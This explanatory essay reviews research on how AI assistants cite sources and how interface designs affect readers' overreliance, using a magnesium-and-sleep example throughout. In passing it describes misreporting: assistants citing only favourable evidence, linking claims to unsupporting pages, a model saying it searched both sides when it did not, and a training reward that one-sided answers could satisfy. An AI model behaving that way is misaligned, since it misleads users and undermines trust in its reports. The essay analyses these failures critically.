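| Ordinary links | 16 | 72 | 76 |
| Links and a stern warning | 8 | 36 | 48 |
| Links and quoted passages | 8 | 72 | 84 |

Both designs halve her overreliance, but the warning does so by making her half as likely to adopt any answer, right or wrong. She therefore also rejects 36 right answers that she would have adopted with ordinary links. The warning is worth having only if adopting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true for questions about drug doses, but probably not for questions about when to take a magnesium tablet.

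Results on trust alone, or on overreliance alone, aren't enough to tell these designs apart. For example, Li and Aral's coloured text lowered average trust, but that doesn't show whether people became better at spotting false claims. Kim and colleagues' clickable sources are closer to the last row, because they reduced agreement with wrong answers and increased agreement with right ones.

### A quoted passage instead of a bare link

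A quoted passage saves the reader from opening a page and searching for the evidence. If this shortens a check from three minutes to 20 seconds and one answer in ten is wrong, checking becomes worthwhile when a wrong answer would waste about five minutes, rather than 43.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can check accurately from passages alone. Participants judged claims that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the claims were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the AI's answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

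People who were shown passages worked faster than those given the full article, and their judgements were about as accurate. People who were shown explanations were also fast, but they accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more of the errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so explanations might work better if the model were told to look for problems.

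Some of the errors were also easy to catch from a single paragraph, such as a wrong answer that put a Scottish study in Alberta. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may be better for complex claims, where the evidence is more likely to be spread over several paragraphs.

How the interface connects the passage to the claim also matters. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of ways to present evidence, notes that when passages appear beside an answer without markers, readers have to work out which passage goes with which claim. Highlighting can help, but it can also mislead. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to maths and reading questions, some with the supporting facts highlighted. The highlights cut the average checking time from 62 seconds to 47, but they also made the students more inclined to believe an answer was right.

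People seem willing to read passages when checking is their task. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people evaluated eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker and could click to reveal two passages of evidence for each claim. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source in about a quarter of cases. But participants in the newer experiment were told that they were there to evaluate claims, an instruction that people using AI at home don't get.

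### What a quotation can't reveal

Quotations make it easier to check whether a cited page supports a claim, but they don't show evidence the assistant omitted, which is on other pages. If the woman's answer quotes the key sentence from each of the three magnesium trials it cites, she can confirm in a minute that all three found a benefit. She still sees nothing from the five trials that didn't find one.

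She may even have a less accurate idea of how much she has checked than she did with bare links, which she knew she hadn't opened. After reading three accurate quotations, she may reasonably feel that she has checked the answer, although she has learned nothing about whether the trials are representative.

A quotation can also leave out a relevant detail from the same page. Software that chooses quotations by matching words in the claim "magnesium helps you fall asleep 12 minutes sooner" will probably pick the sentence that reports the 12 minutes. It could miss that everyone in the trial was over 65 if that detail is in a paragraph about recruitment that doesn't mention sleep or minutes. A longer extract might include the detail but would take longer to read.

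*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes an interface that reveals evidence one sentence at a time, so that readers can stop when they have seen enough. This could save a lot of reading, but readers have to decide when to stop without knowing what the remaining sentences say. If sentences about favourable trials come first, a reader may stop before reaching an unfavourable one. Only five people tried the interface, all with a background in computer science, so we can't tell how often this would happen.

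### Matching every claim to the evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does show some omissions. It splits an answer into separate claims and matches them to claims in a set of research papers. In a side panel, teal cards show the papers' matching claims, each with its evidence, and red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out. The woman could learn from a red card, for example, that everyone in the magnesium trial was over 65.

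The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 people in research roles at NASA, who each edited two AI-written texts about missions to Mars. They used PaperTrail for one text and a simpler interface for the other, which showed the source's exact words when they clicked on a sentence. The experiment therefore compares claim matching with quotations, not with bare links.

PaperTrail lowered average trust in the AI model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but participants left about as much of the AI's text unchanged as they did without it. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Participants also found PaperTrail significantly less usable.

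Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust doesn't necessarily change behaviour. Time pressure may partly explain this. Participants had about 20 minutes for each text, and the system took around 90 seconds to respond to a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

A bigger problem is that the researchers measured reliance by counting how many words people changed, without checking whether the changes corrected errors. Someone who fixed the only error in a text, a single false number, would score almost the same as someone who never looked for errors. The experiment shows that PaperTrail made people more wary, but not whether they became better or worse at judging the text.

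The red cards can also be incomplete. In tests on two existing collections of scientific claims, the software found 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other, so a qualifier can be missing from both the answer and the panel. And the panel covers only the papers in the set, which in this experiment were four chosen by the researchers. If the five unfavourable magnesium trials weren't in the set, they wouldn't appear on any red card.

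### Pointing to the doubtful claims

Readers of a long answer may be willing to check a few claims but not know which ones. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, and ranks most of them using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Clicking a highlight opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

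In a test of U-Lens, 18 people each reviewed two long AI answers, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make only five checks per answer.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

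The reductions in time and wasted checks were statistically significant, but the improvement in judgement wasn't. The study had only 18 people, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

With U-Lens, about 97% of checks were on text that contained an error, so a person who judged everything to be wrong would have been right about 97% of the time. Participants judged the text correctly only 72.5% of the time, so they often failed to recognise an error even after the system had highlighted it and they had looked it up. Because they checked so little accurate text, the study provides almost no evidence on whether U-Lens makes people reject true claims. The researchers also avoided answers that were nearly free of errors. In more accurate answers, more of the highlights would be false alarms.

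Several participants worried about the text that U-Lens didn't highlight. One said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Missing it would be an omission error, like those the students made in the simulated flight task. A trial left out of the text is even harder to flag, because there is no sentence about it to highlight.

### Making readers think first

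Some readers may accept answers out of habit, without considering whether to check them. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

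Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after choosing an answer, waiting 30 seconds or pressing a button. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The middle column contains rough estimates that aren't in the paper, calculated from the other two columns and the fact that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | AI wrong | AI right (implied) | All questions |
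|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Suggestion after an extra step | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

The extra steps more than tripled correct choices when the AI was wrong, and reduced agreement with its wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. But people seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right, which was three times as common, so overall performance barely changed. The steps are still better than the stern warning in the invented table, because the gain on wrong suggestions was much larger than the loss on right ones. They would be most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

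Extra steps helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11% with the extra steps. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation between ratings and performance. On average, people were only slightly less keen to use the system when it had an extra step (3.62 versus 3.78 out of 5), and the difference wasn't significant.

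The experiment had no citations, and the photo gave people something to reason about before they saw the suggestion. During a 30-second wait, the woman can think about magnesium but has no evidence to reason from. Letting her read passages from the sources during the wait might help more, but none of these researchers tested that combination.

### Teaching people how to search

Readers may also not know how to check. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that coaches people in judging online information instead of answering their questions. For example, it encourages them to look into who is behind a website and to compare several sources.

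The 261 participants had to find out whether melatonin helps with jet lag, antioxidants with female subfertility or traction with low back pain. One group had ordinary search results. A second also had an AI Overview, which the researchers had set up to answer incorrectly. A third had both of these and the chatbot.

| | Answered correctly | Opened at least one search result |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
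| Results and a misleading Overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Results, a misleading Overview and the chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The chatbot group scored nine percentage points higher than the group with only the Overview, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. The chatbot group scored about 14 points lower than the people who had only search results. This difference didn't meet the strict standard Bink and colleagues had set for significance, and they write that the two groups matched. It is unclear whether the chatbot undid any of the damage from the Overview.

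The chatbot seems to have taken up time people would otherwise have spent on the search results. Nearly everyone in the chatbot group used it, for an average of about three minutes, and the researchers had expected the study to take seven minutes. It couldn't see what people had searched for or found, so it could offer only general advice. One participant told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Across all three groups, people who opened a search result answered correctly 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, though more careful people may have been more likely to open one.

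Only this design encourages readers to look beyond the sources they already have, which is how the woman could find the five unfavourable trials. But a reader's own search may not return balanced results. In this experiment, search snippets that said only that a treatment worked were about twice as common as those that said only that it didn't. Of first clicks on either kind, 97% were on the favourable kind. About 89% of people correctly answered yes to the melatonin question, while 42% correctly answered no to the antioxidants question and 33% to the traction question.

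## How should an assistant cite so that trust matches the evidence?

An assistant should look for evidence against its answer as well as for it, cite only what it has read, and tell the reader how strong the evidence is. A better interface can help the woman asking about magnesium check the trials an answer cites, but not the trials the answer leaves out. Finding those is mostly up to the assistant and its search provider.

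### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and several rules in the October 2025 edition are relevant to cited answers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a further revision that December, for users under 18. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) serves a similar purpose for Claude models.

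| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Don't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, or steer users by selective emphasis | Don't create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis, though the duty to volunteer information is only a weak one |
| Confidence | Express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
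| Sources | Use reliable sources, cite them when appropriate, and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence | Separate guidelines may cover how to weigh search results, and Anthropic may not publish all of these |

OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably object if an assistant read all eight magnesium trials and reported only the three favourable ones. Their rules may not cover an assistant that never fetches the other five, because OpenAI's rule on omission concerns deliberate withholding and Anthropic describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs.

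Two of OpenAI's other rules come closer. One is that a model that lacks confidence in its answer should gather more information, hedge or explain that it can't answer confidently. But three favourable trials might make a model confident enough to stop searching. The other is that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user words the question. "Why does magnesium help you sleep?" should get the same facts as "Does magnesium help you sleep?", which is only possible if the wording doesn't determine what the assistant searches for.

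Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also change some of these defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions to follow when OpenAI, developers and users give conflicting ones. In one Model Spec example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI treats the one-sided answer as the correct response, but acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A supplement company could perhaps tell its chatbot to favour magnesium in the same way, though OpenAI says that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies.

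### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely the models follow it in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, using 596 short test conversations. An AI grader scored each response from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

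The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score, so it may have favoured its own reading of the rules, though the researchers checked the marking guides against human judgements. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. There are fewer than three conversations for each of the 225 points covered, and Guo and Wolfe list tool use among the areas they still want to expand. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model cites what it finds on the web.

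A model may also do well on a broad test of honesty and still link claims to pages that don't contain them, as GPT-5 seems to have done often in the audit by Seo and colleagues.

### The magnesium answer, rewritten

The woman's original answer said in 26 words that magnesium tablets help people with insomnia fall asleep faster, are safe for most adults and are best taken an hour before bed.

Suppose researchers have run eight trials. Three small ones, including the one in people over 65, found a benefit, and five larger ones didn't. A better answer might look like this.

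| Sentence in the answer | Cited pages |
|---|---|
| Magnesium probably won't help you sleep much, judging by the trials I found. | None |
| Three small trials found a benefit, but five larger ones didn't. | The eight trial reports |
| In one of the three, over-65s taking magnesium fell asleep roughly 12 minutes sooner, give or take 11, but a third of participants dropped out. | The report of that trial |
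| People with kidney disease should ask a doctor first, and the tablets can make some antibiotics less effective. | The health agency's fact sheet and a pharmacy guide |
| I found no good evidence on when to take them. | None |
| I searched for trials with and without a benefit, but could read only the abstracts of two. | None |

The first answer would probably lead her to buy the tablets, and the second probably wouldn't. She could not have discovered this by checking the first answer's links, which might all have been accurate.

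The opening sentence has no link because its claim isn't on any of the pages. The words "judging by" show that it is the assistant's own conclusion from the eight trials. A link to one of the trial reports would suggest that the researchers had drawn that conclusion.

The third sentence includes the participants' age and the number who dropped out, but not the dose. An assistant can't include every detail, but it can choose qualifiers by the test OpenAI uses for expressing uncertainty, which is whether it would or should affect what the user does. If the woman is 30, learning that everyone in the trial was over 65 might well change her mind. If she already has a bottle of 100 mg tablets, the assistant should add the dose too.

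The revised answer replaces "safe for most adults" with the exceptions, which are more useful to anyone they apply to. It omits the advice about bedtime because the only source was the blog of a company that sells the tablets. The assistant could have kept the advice and linked to the blog, but saying that it found no good evidence is more accurate and shorter.

An assistant that cites a trial after reading only the abstract should say so, because an abstract can overstate a study's findings. It shouldn't cite a page if it has seen only the title in search results. A separate program shouldn't add links afterwards to pages the model never read, unless the interface makes clear that the answer didn't come from them.

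She has most reason to doubt the last sentence, because a language model can write that it searched for both kinds of trial whether or not it did. But the software that runs the searches can record them exactly, so the system could write this sentence from that record or show the queries beside the answer.

### Searching for the opposite conclusion

An assistant can counter a leading question by running a second search for the opposite conclusion before it writes its answer. If its first query was "how magnesium improves sleep", its second might be "magnesium insomnia no effect". This would give it a chance to find the five unfavourable trials.

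Finding evidence on both sides isn't enough, though, because there is often some whichever side is right. Suppose, as before, that a trial has a 60% chance of finding a benefit if magnesium works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If researchers have run 25 trials and magnesium works, at least three will almost certainly be favourable and at least three unfavourable. If magnesium doesn't work, the chance of this is still about 90%. An answer that says only that some studies found a benefit and others didn't is therefore nearly useless.

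The number of trials on each side is much more informative. About 15 of the 25 trials would be favourable if magnesium works, compared with about five if it doesn't. Even a count is crude, since one large, careful trial can be stronger evidence than several small ones. That is why the rewritten answer mentions that the five unfavourable trials were larger.

### Training a model to cite faithfully

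Instructions alone may not produce these habits. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to avoid inaccuracies in their summaries, most overgeneralised more. Developers can instead reward good citations during training, using software to score a model's attempts and adjusting the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward of this kind for a model that does long research tasks. Software splits the model's answer into claims and notes which passages each claim cites. It then calculates the share of citations that point to a passage that was actually stored. An answer with no citations gets zero on this part.

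A second AI model gives each cited claim 1 point if the cited passages together fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it. An uncited claim earns 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. An answer with one fully supported claim, one partly supported claim and one that lacks a needed citation averages 0.5. The final reward combines this average, a version of citation recall, with citation precision and the share of citations that point to real passages.

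This should discourage invented references and unsupported claims. But an answer that accurately cited only the three favourable trials could still get full marks, because the judge compares claims only with the passages the answer cites. *DR Tulu* also uses rubrics, or lists of criteria, which could reward an answer for covering both sides. The judge is given extracts, so a claim that leaves out "over 65" may pass if the extract doesn't mention age. And an assistant that cites nothing because it honestly reports finding no good evidence gets zero on the first part of the reward.

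*ATTRICITE* (2026) tackles the narrower task of finding the right source for a given passage. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on passages from published papers to identify the paper each one cited. The model searches, reads what it finds and picks one paper. It can pick only from papers it has retrieved, which rules out invented references, but it could still pick one it had barely looked at.

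The model made eight attempts at each of 350 training passages, and the reward depended only on its final choice, not on how it searched. The researchers compared 22 saved versions of the model on only 60 other passages. If a version is right half the time, chance alone can easily move its score on so few passages by up to 13 percentage points either way, so the top score may be partly due to luck.

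The researchers describe the author's own citation as a proxy for the right one, and an example in *CiteGuard* (2025) shows why. *CiteGuard* presents a citation-checking tool that also supplied the search environment for *ATTRICITE*. An author writing about behavioural cloning (training a system to imitate examples) had cited a 1988 paper on a self-driving vehicle. The tool suggested a 2001 paper on behavioural cloning itself. Human reviewers judged both papers relevant, but a reward based on the author's choice would have counted the 2001 paper as a mistake.

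### How accurate are automatic checkers?

People can't check millions of citations, so most large audits and training systems rely on an AI judge. The judge Seo and colleagues used agreed with people on fidelity 90.5% of the time.

Raw agreement can overstate how reliable a judge is, because two judges who both approve most citations will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judge's kappa ranged from 0.788 to 0.879 across its five classification tasks. This is good enough to estimate a failure rate across hundreds of thousands of citations, but the judge may still be wrong about the particular citation a reader cares about.

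How much a checker reads also affects its verdict. In one *CiteGuard* example, a version of the tool that read papers processed about 75,900 tokens, while a version that searched within their text processed about 19,200. The two versions chose different papers for the same sentence. A company checking every citation in every answer would be tempted to use the cheaper method.

### What would a "verified" badge mean?

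A company could have a second AI check each citation and put a "verified" badge beside those that pass. Suppose 300 of 1,000 citations don't support their claims, and the checker is right 90% of the time about both good and bad citations. It would give badges to 630 of the 700 good ones and 30 of the 300 bad ones. The badge would be useful in this case, because only about one in 22 would be wrong.

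But the checker may well miss more bad citations than this. If the writing model dropped "over 65" because the extract it read didn't mention age, a checker that reads the same extract will probably approve the sentence. The table shows what happens if the checker catches only half the bad citations. The last row uses the earlier model, in which a check takes three minutes and reveals 70% of errors.

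| | Checker catches 90% of bad citations | Checker catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Good citations with a badge (of 700) | 630 | 630 |
| Bad citations with a badge (of 300) | 30 | 150 |
| Share of badges that are wrong | 4.5% | 19% |
| Loss that would make a reader's own check worthwhile | 94 minutes | 22 minutes |

A reader who believes the first column when the second is true will skip every check where the loss is between 22 and 94 minutes, though those checks are worthwhile. She makes the same mistake as someone who trusts an answer because it has links, but she also believes somebody has followed those links.

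There is some evidence that a second AI's agreement persuades people. In the games of *AI, Take the Wheel*, wrong advice misled teams far more often when two AI models agreed on it. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that an AI-made comparison of claims and evidence lowered trust. Their interface pointed out unsupported and missing claims, whereas a badge only marks success. They also cite earlier work on an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something without checking the evidence. Neither experiment tested a badge, so its effect on readers is unknown.

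Even a perfect check of whether sources support claims would miss unsuitable sources and selective citation. Of all the citations that Seo and colleagues examined, 19.8% failed only because the source was unsuitable. These were more than a quarter of the citations that passed on fidelity, and all of them would get a badge. The three favourable magnesium trials would also get badges in an answer that left out the other five.

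A narrower label such as "A second AI found this claim on the cited page" would be less misleading than "verified". Companies could also show warnings beside only the citations that fail, though readers may then assume the others have been verified.

### Longer answers, false balance and hedging

The rewritten magnesium answer has 94 words, up from 26. At 240 words a minute, the extra 68 take about 17 seconds to read, which seems worthwhile to avoid wasting money on tablets. But some readers will stop after the first line, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. Longer answers may also need more sources. Seo and colleagues found that as answers included more citations, fidelity failures fell from 35% to 28%, but the share of unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%.

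The most important parts of the answer fit in 23 words, fewer than the original: "Probably not much: three small trials found a benefit but five larger ones didn't. Ask a doctor first if you have kidney disease." The assistant could offer the rest to anyone who wants it. For an actor's age, one sentence and one link are enough.

Routinely searching for the opposite conclusion could also create false balance, since someone on the web disagrees with almost everything, even that the Earth is round. But the assistant doesn't have to report the opposing evidence it finds at length, or at all. OpenAI asks for attention in proportion to the evidence, and for a plain answer when there is no valid opposing view, such as "yes" when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. A model can still misjudge the proportions, which is a good reason to give the number and size of the trials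 along with the verdict.

Hedging can hide a clear answer too. If the assistant had written that the evidence on magnesium is mixed and individual results may vary, the answer would have been hard to fault but not much help. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty. It also says it doesn't want Claude to add excessive caveats.

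OpenAI ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. When to hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. If the outcomes are worth 3, 2, 0, −2 and −6 points, an assistant does best by answering confidently when it is more than 80% sure, hedging between 50% and 80%, and declining to answer below 50%. If the question is about a drug interaction and a confident wrong answer is worth −36, it should answer confidently only when it is more than 97% sure. This works only if the assistant judges its own reliability accurately, and a model that has read only three of eight trials, all favourable, will probably be too sure.

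### Isn't checking the reader's job?

Some people would argue that readers are responsible for what they believe, and that an assistant has done its part once it provides the links. This is clearly right for lawyers, who have a duty to the court and the training to read a case. It also has some merit for everyone else, because if an assistant did all the checking, readers would have even less reason to check and would be worse at catching the errors that remained.

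But the work is much easier for the assistant. It can run a second search in seconds and compare a sentence with a page it already has open, while the woman would need several minutes for each source and might not understand the statistics. People open the sources in AI Overviews about 1% of the time, so most of the checking won't happen if it is left to readers.

The assistant doesn't know whether she has kidney disease or is about to start antibiotics, so only she can decide which sentences matter to her and which are worth three minutes of checking. She can do that with the rewritten answer because it mentions kidney disease and antibiotics, which the original did not.
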